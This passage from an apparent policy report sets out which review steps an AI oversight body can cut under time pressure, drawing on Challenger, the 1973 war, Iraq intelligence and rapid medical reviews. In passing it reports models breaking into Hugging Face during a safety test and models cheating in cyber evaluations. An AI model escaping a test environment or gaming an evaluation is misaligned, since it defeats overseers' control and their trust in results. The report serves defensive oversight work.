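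An alert that spring had made Zeira's view harder to challenge. Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, but Zeira thought an attack unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway, at a cost of millions of dollars. When no attack came, Zeira's reputation rose.

Confidence in Zeira's judgment should not have risen much when no war came in the spring of 1973. Suppose he had put the chance of war that spring at 10 per cent and Elazar had put it at 40 per cent. Peace would then have been 90 per cent likely if Zeira was right and 60 per cent likely if Elazar was, so the absence of war favoured Zeira's estimate by only 1.5 to 1. Historians also disagree about whether Egypt had planned to attack in May and then postponed.

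In the week before the October 1973 war, a junior Israeli intelligence officer named Binyamin Siman-Tov wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not send the report on to headquarters. In *The "Special Means of Collection"*, Uri Bar-Joseph (2013) describes a worse failure. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had left Israel's secret listening devices switched off for most of that week. The devices could have picked up preparations inside Egypt, and Israel's leaders were reassured when they heard nothing from them.

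Two more days would have put far more reservists at the front. But the analysts had already watched the build-up for about a week, and while they held to the Concept, each new report looked to them like evidence of an exercise. They needed to ask when someone had last confirmed the Concept and whether their best source was working.

The Agranat Commission recommended giving more weight to dissenting opinions, and Israel made reforms. But Copple finds the same habits behind the surprise of October 2023, when Israeli intelligence dismissed Hamas's attack plan as too ambitious. A formal right to dissent evidently does not ensure that people in charge take dissenters seriously.

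### The Challenger launch, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that sealed these joints became less resilient in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen the danger the day before the launch. Freezing temperatures were forecast, and the engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. They argued their case that evening in a telephone conference that lasted about two and a half hours. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

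Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission under William Rogers that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and they had too little data to do so. The senior officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard of the engineers' objection.

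The commission also found an error in how the participants compared past flights. They looked only at the seven flights that had suffered O-ring damage. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F (24°C), and damage had occurred at both ends of the range. The commission's chart of these flights showed no obvious link between damage and cold.

The comparison left out the flights without damage. NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights:

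| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data. It would still have been a strong reason to wait, and anyone with the flight list could have calculated it in minutes.

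Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), did a fuller calculation in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used only data from before the accident. Each shuttle had six of these joints, each with a main O-ring and a backup. The statisticians fitted a curve for the probability p that a main O-ring would suffer damage at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit:

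log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t.

The negative coefficient of t, the temperature, means that the risk rises as the temperature falls. At 60°F (16°C), the curve gives each of the six main rings a probability of damage of p = 0.14, so the expected number of damaged rings is less than one. At 31°F (−1°C), taken as the temperature at the Challenger launch, p is 0.82 and the expected number is about five.

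Damage to a main ring destroys a shuttle only if gas gets past it and the backup fails too. Dalal and colleagues estimated the chances of those further steps and put the probability of catastrophic failure in a 31°F launch at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

These numbers are rough because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the curve had to extend 22 degrees beyond the data. Michael Lavine (1991) objected in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* that other curves fit the same flights and give very different answers at 31°F. But that uncertainty was a reason to wait. With seven lives at stake and a short delay as the alternative, even a 2 per cent risk would have been hard to justify.

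Time pressure mattered here because the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare their charts. But NASA had set the deadline and could have moved it, and Thiokol had known about O-ring damage for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had gradually come to treat the damage as normal because each damaged shuttle had returned safely. A longer conference might have brought out the flights missing from the charts, but it would not necessarily have stopped people from seeing the damage as normal.

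AI assessors can repeat the error if they collect only a new model's striking successes. They also need its failures and older models' results on the same tasks.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, senators asked for a formal estimate of the country's weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies produced one in about three weeks, although such estimates normally took months. Their analysts had a single day-long meeting to agree on the draft.

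Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, quote the main prewar intelligence judgment, that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". American forces found no evidence of such a programme after the invasion, so this case, unlike the others, was a false alarm.

The analysts had reasons for their suspicion. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had hidden them and had repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. But much of the specific evidence was poor. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005, found that American military intelligence had distributed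 almost 100 reports from him without trying to establish whether he was truthful. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him directly.

The estimate also used reporting from another defector whom military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. The warning went out in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his earlier report, and the analysts who used it did not connect it to the warning. Some of their colleagues knew he was unreliable, but the system had no dependable way to attach that knowledge to his reporting.

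Three agencies recorded objections in the classified text of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, but these did not change its main conclusions. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread biological agents.

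The CIA released an unclassified version of the intelligence estimate on Iraq on 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies had approved the secret one, and left out most of the caveats. The classified sentence about Iraq's programmes had begun with "We judge that". The public version dropped those words and so presented a judgment as a fact. It also omitted which agencies disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

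Curveball's first reports dated from 2000, so the agencies had already had over two years to check him or label his claims as unverified. More time might have produced a more careful text, but keeping the words "We judge that" would have required no extra time.

Better reviewing might not have produced the correct answer, however. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) argues that, given what was known, the most plausible conclusion was still that Iraq had active programmes, but that analysts should have been much less confident in it. This matters for a rapid assessment because decision-makers who know how uncertain a finding is can ask for more evidence before they act, even if the finding is wrong.

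### How far the pattern holds

| Case | Failed step | Role of time |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Confirming that warnings had reached both commanders and that they understood them | Minor over the ten days; serious in the last hours |
| Cuba estimate, September 1962 | Testing the assumption about Soviet caution and looking where missiles might be | Minor for the drafters; new photographs would have helped more than extra weeks |
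| Israel, 1973 | Checking whether the Concept still held and whether the listening devices were on | Minor for the analysts; decisive for calling up reservists |
| Challenger, 1986 | Comparing all earlier flights, including those without damage | Moderate; NASA could have moved its own deadline |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Checking sources and carrying doubts into the public text | Moderate for the drafting; minor for sources that were months or years old |

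Untested assumptions and unchecked sources did more harm in these cases than time pressure did. Most of the missing checks would have been quick. Someone could have asked Short what he knew, added 16 flights to a chart or asked whether a device was on. The hard part was noticing that a check was needed, which people in a hurry are less likely to do. Time pressure may therefore have done more harm than the table suggests, by encouraging people to rely on what they already believed.

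Blaming failures on doubtful assumptions is also a little too easy. Wohlstetter points out that nobody can interpret even a photograph without a large body of assumptions, some much less certain than others. An inquiry can therefore find a doubtful assumption behind almost any failure, and probably behind some successes too. Kent claimed that formal estimates had correctly predicted foreign governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases, using the same kind of reasoning that failed over Cuba. Assessors can't test every assumption, but they can pick out the one or two that would overturn the finding if false, and spend the available hours on those.

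Hindsight makes the neglected clues look more obvious than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were also told how the event had ended rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned. Members of an inquiry know the ending, so they can immediately pick out Siman-Tov's report, which his superiors had to find among many others.

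Selecting only failures is a more serious problem, and a longer list of disasters will not solve it. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a guide for analysts, draws on more than two dozen cases and finds that analysts repeatedly held fixed ideas and were reluctant to raise false alarms. But every case in the study was a surprise. Suppose that an agency makes 100 hurried judgments, that 10 fail, and that 9 of those 10 relied on an unchecked source. If 81 of the 90 successful judgments also relied on one, the failure rate is 10 per cent either way (9 out of 90 with an unchecked source, 1 out of 10 without). In that example, checking the source would have made no difference, although anyone who studied only the failures would probably blame the unchecked sources.

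Studying only the hurried judgments that failed repeats the mistake of the participants in the Challenger conference, who studied only the damaged flights. To estimate how often hurried judgments fail, or how much a particular check helps, researchers would also need the successes, including the lucky ones, but few governments hold inquiries into those. It is also difficult to sort judgments into successes and failures. The essay *On the Accuracy* gives the example of an estimate of 500 Soviet missiles when there turn out to be 510, and asks how large the gap must be before the estimate counts as wrong.

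## Which review steps can be shortened and which cannot

Most of the checks that people skipped in the cases from Pearl Harbor to Iraq would have been quick. An assessor with a week still can't complete a full evaluation, because some of the steps take longer than that. Somebody has to choose which steps to do, and should be able to defend the choice afterwards.

### A rule for keeping or cutting a step

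A review step earns its time if it might change what someone does. Let p be the chance that the step turns a wrong decision into a right one, L the loss that this avoids, and C the cost of waiting for the step. Assessors should keep the step if

p × L > C.

Suppose a wrong decision causes 100 units of harm and the delay from a review step causes 5. A step with a 15 per cent chance of reversing the error prevents 15 units of harm on average, so it should stay, while a step with a 0.5 per cent chance prevents only half a unit and can be dropped. The dividing line is a 5 per cent chance. Nobody will know the chance precisely, but rough guesses are often enough because many steps fall far from the line.

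A step's p depends on its effect on the decision, not on how much it would improve the report. If a test would correct several scores but the minister would do the same thing either way, its p is zero. It also depends on which steps the team has already taken, since a second check that catches the same mistakes as the first adds little. A hasty step can also turn a right decision into a wrong one, and assessors should subtract that expected loss from the step's value.

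C covers only the delay to the finding. A two-day step that runs alongside a three-day step adds no delay, though it still takes staff time.

An oversight body can estimate p by recording which steps changed its findings in past assessments, but it would need a long record. A step that changes the decision 7 per cent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of changing nothing in 40 assessments. Even a perfect log of the 40 or so evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 would therefore not be enough to establish firmly that a step falls below the 5 per cent line. Hurried guesses are worse, because people tend to see little point in a check that could contradict what they already believe.

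### When something cannot be undone

An irreversible event changes both L and C. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, assessors who wrongly call it harmless can correct themselves a week later, and the company can then restrict it. The mistake causes one week of harm, say 10 units. Completing a step with a 15 per cent chance of catching the mistake before publication would prevent an average of only 1.5 units, which is less than the 5 units lost by waiting. The assessors should publish and finish the step afterwards.

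Now suppose the developer is about to publish the model's weights. A correction a week later will not bring them back, so the loss returns to 100 units and the step is worth 15 units. The assessors should finish the step before the developer publishes the weights.

An approaching release of a model's weights is a reason to check more only while a warning can still do some good. A two-day delay does little harm if hospitals will still have time to patch their systems before the release. If a third day would make the warning too late to be useful, waiting loses all the benefit the warning would have had. If that benefit is 30 units and the remaining review step is worth 15, the step no longer justifies the wait. The assessors should then publish a provisional finding without the step and continue working.

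A government should check more before it does something it can't easily take back, such as publicly accusing a foreign company of an attack. It can check less before an interim measure, because a mistaken measure does less harm if the government can lift it the following week. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba had this advantage over an air strike.

### Sorting the steps

The table applies the rule to the main steps of an assessment.

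| Review step | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run earlier models on the same tests | Done in advance | It requires nothing from the new model |
| Build a secure test environment and agree access | Done in advance | Engineering and negotiation can take weeks |
| Name the decision-maker and the thresholds for action | Done in advance | People who have seen the result may choose a threshold to suit it |
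| Test separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and biology | Run in parallel | The teams do not need each other's results |
| Build the case against the emerging finding | Run in parallel | A colleague can start on the first day |
| Raise the testing budget until scores stop rising | Cut with a known loss | Scores become lower bounds |
| Have a second person read every transcript | Cut with a known loss | Readers miss more cheating and more real successes |
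| Run trials with human volunteers | Cut with a known loss | Nobody learns directly how much the model helps a novice |
| Reproduce the decisive result and read its transcripts | Never cut | It takes hours, and errors are common |
| Check the assumption or source that could overturn the finding | Never cut | It is often quick, and the finding depends on it |
| State the confidence and list the skipped steps | Never cut | It takes minutes, and readers need it to use the finding |

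Measuring older models and building the test environment are best done in advance. A team that measures older models during launch week takes staff and computing time away from the new one. It is also more likely to leave something out, as the Challenger engineers did when they had an afternoon to compare past flights. A team that builds its isolation measures overnight could cause an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

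Teams can run tests in parallel only if they have enough access to the model. If two teams share one capped connection, their tests queue up. Drafting the case against the finding doesn't require access to the model, so one person outside the testing team can do it from the developer's documents and the early scores. Hearing the case takes an hour.

Assessors may **cut some steps with a known loss** because they can tell readers what is missing. After a short test, for example, they can report that "the model did not finish the range within 20 million tokens." The testing budget belongs in this group only if the model has already succeeded. If it has failed and officials would take that as a reason to relax, a larger budget may matter more than any other step. Human trials also belong in this group, whatever they might reveal, because recruiting volunteers and running them through a laboratory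 task takes more than a week.

**Some checks should never be cut.** UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the chance that a decisive success is not genuine is well above any reasonable threshold for skipping these checks. If the model completed a cyber range in two attempts out of ten, the testers must read both transcripts. They should also sample the failures, in case a broken tool caused them. When nobody outside the company can reproduce a result, the finding should be worded as "the developer reports" instead of "the model can".

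These steps should never be shortened, even though the rule is based on a tradeoff, because they pass the test under almost any plausible numbers. Fixing them beforehand also spares tired people a choice that they tend to make badly. In an emergency, such as an intruder inside a hospital's network, staff should disconnect the machines immediately, and the assessment can start afterward.

### What medicine has measured

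Medical researchers have tested some of these shortcuts. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, selects the relevant ones by fixed criteria and combines their results. According to *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016), such reviews often take more than a year. A rapid review shortens or skips some stages for people who must decide sooner.

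One common shortcut is to have one person instead of two screen the studies for relevance. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that this saves about 60 per cent of screening time. It also cites a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which single screeners missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies on average, compared with 3 per cent for pairs.

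Before rounding, a single screener missed 13.4 per cent of relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5 per cent. If the two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, and a study was kept whenever either of them noticed it, a pair would miss about 1.8 per cent (0.134 × 0.134). The trial's result is close to that, so the screeners' mistakes seem to have been largely independent. Teams that use AI models to read transcripts can't assume the same, because two models from one developer may well miss the same thing.

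The share of studies missed by single screening also varies widely. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered the existing tests and found a median of 5 per cent missed, but *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* gives the range as 0 to 58 per cent. Experience explains some of the difference. *Performing rapid reviews* cites a study in which experienced screeners missed 3 per cent and less experienced ones 6 per cent. The paper recommends that a second person check everything the first one excluded, if time allows.

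An AI team could copy that compromise by having one experienced tester read all the transcripts and a second read only those the first dismissed as harmless or as plain failures.

A missed study matters only if it would have changed the conclusion, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection* found only two earlier projects that had examined this. In one, single screening with software that ranked the studies changed no conclusions. In the other, single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

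Other researchers have compared whole reviews. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* describes 21 medicines that Scotland's advisory body reviewed rapidly and its English counterpart, NICE, reviewed in full. They reached similar conclusions on 20. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* describes six rapid reviews whose later peer-reviewed versions differed in conclusion only once. It also reports that one team's rapid review found potato peel effective for treating burns, while another group's systematic review, with literature searches for the same dates, found that it was not.

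These results are encouraging, but less so than they look. With 21 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be nearly one in four. The six pairs compared early and final versions of the same work, so they were likely to agree anyway. Agreement between two reviews also doesn't show that either is correct.

*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample. It recalculated the results of 2,512 systematic reviews as if the reviewers had searched only one database, left out older or smaller studies, or used only the largest trial, and concluded that such shortcuts can change the answer. It classed a shift of less than 5 per cent in the estimated effect as unimportant and one of 30 per cent or more as large. AI testers who want to measure their own shortcuts need similar thresholds, or they will argue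 afterwards over whether the quick score was close enough.

None of this gives a value for p, the chance that a step changes the decision, and *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* calls research on that question extremely limited. But *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* used a method that could estimate p. The researchers redid three published reviews with a shorter search and one screener, recalculated the results, and asked the original reviewers whether the reduced evidence would have changed their conclusions. An oversight body could do the same with one of its own finished evaluations by removing everything the testers learned after the third day and asking officials what they would have decided.

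Unlike a second screener in medicine, who can find a study that the first one missed, a second reader can't find an ability that the model never displayed.

Rapid reviewers should still describe their methods in detail. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews* found that they often described them in much less detail than people conducting full reviews did. Writing the methods down takes little time, and without them readers can't tell which shortcuts the reviewers took.

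### Outbreak assessments in 48 hours

Public health agencies work even faster. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require national governments to assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment.

WHO's 2012 manual on rapid risk assessment begins with choosing a team and agreeing on the questions. The team then examines the hazard (what is making people ill, and how severely), the exposure (how many people may come into contact with it) and the context (such as whether local hospitals could cope). It rates the overall risk based on the likelihood of spread and the consequences, states how confident it is in the rating, and repeats the assessment when the facts change.

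The three headings suit AI well. The hazard is what the model can do, the exposure is how many people can access it, and the context is how well defended the likely targets are. AI evaluations mostly concern the hazard.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) issued its guidance in 2011, for assessments that experts usually finish in 24 to 48 hours. In stage zero, preparation, staff list experts and information sources and plan their literature search before any outbreak. Once an outbreak begins, they collect facts about it, run the search, extract the evidence, appraise its quality, and estimate the risk from its probability and impact.

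Both agencies save time by searching less widely, but they still set the question at the start and judge the quality of the evidence near the end. This fits the sorting above but does not prove that the procedure gives correct answers. Outbreak teams also have an advantage that AI testers lack, because a laboratory can often identify a known virus within hours.

Before a report goes out, someone should compare its wording with the assessors' conclusion. This takes a minute, and mistakes can happen even in a step as simple as stating the conclusion. In January 2020 WHO assessed the global risk from the new coronavirus as high but wrongly described it as moderate in three daily reports. It corrected the error on 26 January.

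### What has to be ready beforehand

The AI equivalent of ECDC's stage zero starts with baselines. An oversight body should rerun its tests on recent models whenever a major model appears or its agent software improves, because better software can raise old models' scores too. It also needs an isolated test environment that somebody has tried to break out of, computing time available at short notice, and a list of outside specialists who have already agreed to help.

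People need to be prepared as well. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government decide which agency is responsible for what in an AI emergency, write response plans with agreed triggers, and hold regular drills to find faults in the plans. They also proposed a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors inside AI companies. Their recommendations are based on three hypothetical scenarios, so they identify possible gaps but don't rank them.

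In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues offer a way to rank the review steps. Governments usually list risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not foresee a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The paper suggests that governments instead ask which of their abilities would help across many different crises.

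The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. It describes each class by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. The search for scenarios then covers all eight combinations in each class, to avoid collecting only the scenarios that come easily to mind. In an American list from the 2000s, for example, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the abilities that the government then built.

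In this scheme, a capability is an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether each capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

Officials can filter the resulting table by their priorities. A cautious government might look for "no-regret" capabilities, which apply in many scenarios, score at least 2 for effectiveness and do not have the worst score for side effects. Another government might look only for capabilities that have no substitute in the most severe scenarios.

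In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities and judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13. Coordination ranked near the top under most decision rules, so the team recommends two inexpensive measures: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking working relationships with developers and allied regulators in advance.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters thought that 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, a government would have all 12 ready only 28 per cent of the time. That is a strong argument for finding the weakest capability if the 12 really have no substitutes, but in practice officials often find a partial substitute.

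The authors treat these results as tentative. The research team did the rating itself, at most two people rated each capability, and nobody knows how well an untried government power would work. The method also doesn't determine when a government should act. The recommendation to name a lead institution is still convincing, because it requires few resources and Wasil and colleagues reached a similar one using a different approach.

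The raters' second question also helps sort review steps. If a competent team could not, without preparation, complete a step by the deadline, the step belongs in the "done in advance" group.

The British government announced on 12 October that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

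The most useful drill would be timed. A team would receive a model from last year, along with its launch-day publicity, and have three days to write a finding. The organisers would then compare the finding with what later, longer testing established. This would test the plan and add to the record from which the body estimates p.

### Access is the weak point

An oversight body can prepare all this and still have no model to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. This problem arose soon after the institute was founded. Developers agreed to testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Computer Weekly later wrote that MPs were concerned by reports that AISI could not get some of the models.

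On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI for the second time in a month, and quotes an American official who called the request standard policy for every new frontier model.

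The administration then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. The Cabinet Office confirmed the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest models.

The interruption lasted 17 days, longer than the planned gap between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, so it could have lasted through an entire rapid assessment. AISI could presumably have used the public versions in the meantime, but their safeguards hide part of what a model can do.

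Before a crisis, testers and a developer can agree in writing on how many days the testers get, how much traffic they may send, whether they receive a version without refusals, and what they may publish. Such an agreement would not have settled the September dispute, because the obstacle was a request from the developers' own government. Testers therefore also need a backup plan for testing the public version of a model, and a partner abroad who may have better access. The joint British and American work on Kimi K3 shows that such a partnership can produce a finding within a week.

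*Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 18 November 2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to compel access and weak protection against irreversible releases.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for testing before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* that Reynolds feared Britain might regulate and then lose "access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

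Reynolds has a point, since a law cannot make a company offer its newest model in Britain. But Britain lost early access in September without passing such a law, so the voluntary arrangement carries the same risk. Byrne's lever works only on companies that want British customers, so it would not affect a foreign developer that posts its weights online.

The government has meanwhile sought some new powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new clause in the bill more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A power limited to serious incidents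 would probably threaten early access less than a general testing duty would, because it would not affect companies that never have such an incident. It would help with incidents like the Hugging Face break-in but would be of little use in the week a model launches.

### Fixed deadlines

Some proposals would set a deadline for the assessment. The best known is *Red Lines* (June 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department had published only three such assessments, all weeks or months late.

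In its full report, CNAS wants the department to announce beforehand which developers it will cover, including at least the seven leading Chinese ones, and to use a standard set of tests. At a minimum, these would measure how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on the model, how easily a user can jailbreak it, and how far it repeats the Chinese government's positions. Classified parts would reach officials within 96 hours. Congress would provide $10–20 million a year, or $500,000 to $1 million per release if the seven developers made 20 major releases annually.

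The proposal addresses a real failure. CNAS says CAISI had already finished its analyses when the delays occurred, so the time was spent deciding whether to publish. With a fixed date, nervous managers would no longer make that decision. A finding on Kimi K3 would have been due by July 19, and hospitals that needed a week to patch could have used it if it came by the 20th.

Three days is enough for the minimum tests, which mostly involve sending the model prepared prompts and scoring the answers. In its 2025 reports, for example, CAISI measured political alignment with 190 questions. But these tests mostly show whether a model is safe for its users. Testing whether an attacker could use it to break into a power company takes longer. CNAS also asks for an evaluation of capabilities but doesn't show how much of one can be done in 72 hours. If CAISI published only the minimum test results on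 the third day, readers might take findings about censorship as evidence that the model is unlikely to help with cyberattacks.

The gap between 72 and 96 hours adds to that risk. The public would read the open part up to a day before officials received the classified part, which might contain the worst news. The open part should at least say that more is to come.

When a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day, as many Chinese developers do, even a 72-hour assessment finishes after the release, which cannot be undone. The assessment can still help companies decide whether to adopt the model and help defenders decide what to patch.

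CNAS limits the deadline to Chinese models because American developers publish more documentation and submit to outside testing. That is a fair reason to spend scarce money on Chinese models first, but a weak one for setting no deadline for American models, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were American. CNAS's complaint that AISI's publications had never mentioned a Chinese model was out of date within weeks, when AISI helped assess Kimi K3.

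Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the US government should be able to evaluate a new foreign model within days but cannot yet do so. It proposes that the government choose which risks matter, pay outside evaluators to build the tests before a crisis, and interpret the results itself. Scale AI builds and runs evaluations, so it would profit from this arrangement. It also works for model developers, so the government would need to know which evaluators had clients among the companies being tested.

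CNAS believes that CAISI could already work quickly if its leaders told it to, while Scale says the ability does not exist. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and the Kimi K3 assessment came a week after launch, which suggests that CNAS is closer to right about one-week judgments. No comparable case shows that CAISI can judge cyber capability soundly in three days. Scale's advice to build tests early is sound regardless of who sells them, and ECDC gave its outbreak teams similar advice in 2011.

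A fixed 72-hour deadline also tempts staff to drop whatever is unfinished near the end, which may be the transcript review. The directive that sets the deadline should therefore name the steps that nobody may cut. If the testers have not finished those steps in time, they should still publish on schedule, say which steps are incomplete, and give the hour at which they expect to finish them.

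## Checking the first report and setting the question

An assessment usually starts from someone else's claim, such as a developer's launch post, a researcher's demonstration or a call from one company about another's product. On the first day, the assessors should work out what is being claimed before they plan any tests, because otherwise they may spend the rest of the week on a question that doesn't matter.

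### The first day in order

Assessors should first write down the claim in the words of the person who made it. Claims become exaggerated as people pass them on, even when everyone is honest. After a few phone calls, "the model found a known flaw in one program" can become "the model can break into banks". The record should include the model and version, the prompts, the number of attempts, the output and the time of the test. The time matters because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the filters overnight, so a method that worked one day may fail the next.

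At this stage, the assessor needs to establish what the report means by "jailbreak", because people use the word both for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, and for narrow ones, which unlock a single kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic would be scoring its own models, so it shouldn't have the last word on severity. But an assessor can use the four criteria as a checklist and ask the source about any that the report doesn't cover.

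Assessors should next ask who made the claim and what they stand to gain. A developer may want attention for a record score, and a rival may want to cause alarm. An interested party can still be right, so a motive makes checking more urgent but is no reason to dismiss the claim. A claim that goes against its maker's interests deserves slightly more belief. Assessors should also ask how each source learned of the finding, since five sources may all have read the same report.

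Someone outside the source's team should then try to reproduce the result, and one or two attempts are not enough. If a technique works one time in five, there is about a one-in-three chance that five attempts will all fail (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 attempts to bring the chance of total failure below 5 per cent.

The testers should also give the same prompts to older models and to competitors' models, with the same tools and budget. If an already publicly available model does just as well, the claim may be true but still be a poor reason to act against the new model. This comparison is limited because two models that both find a simple flaw may differ greatly on a hard one.

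Before the day ends, the assessors need to know who will use the answer, what options that person has, and when an answer would come too late to help. An outside event may set that deadline, or an official may have chosen it. It is worth asking which, because an official may be able to allow another day.

### Writing a question that evidence can answer

"Is the new model safe?" is a bad question because it doesn't specify the danger, the user or what the model is being compared with. Testers could work for a year without answering it, and a minister would not know how to act on either a yes or a no.

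A better version is "Using the reported technique, can a person without specialist training get this model to complete a cyberattack that no other publicly available model completes with the same tools and budget?" Testers can set tasks to answer this and count the results. The assessors should also record what the decision-maker expects to do for each answer, such as asking the company to withdraw the model if the answer is yes, or to repair the filter at its normal pace if the answer is no. If both answers would lead to the same action, the assessors need another question.

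A question can also be too narrow. "Does this prompt still work?" is easy to test, but the company can make the answer "no" by blocking that prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

### The EU's formal alert

A formal route for raising the alarm requires written reasons, unlike a phone call to a minister from someone with the right contacts. The EU's AI Act provides such a route by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office. Only the panel can send one, so an outside researcher would have to persuade its members.

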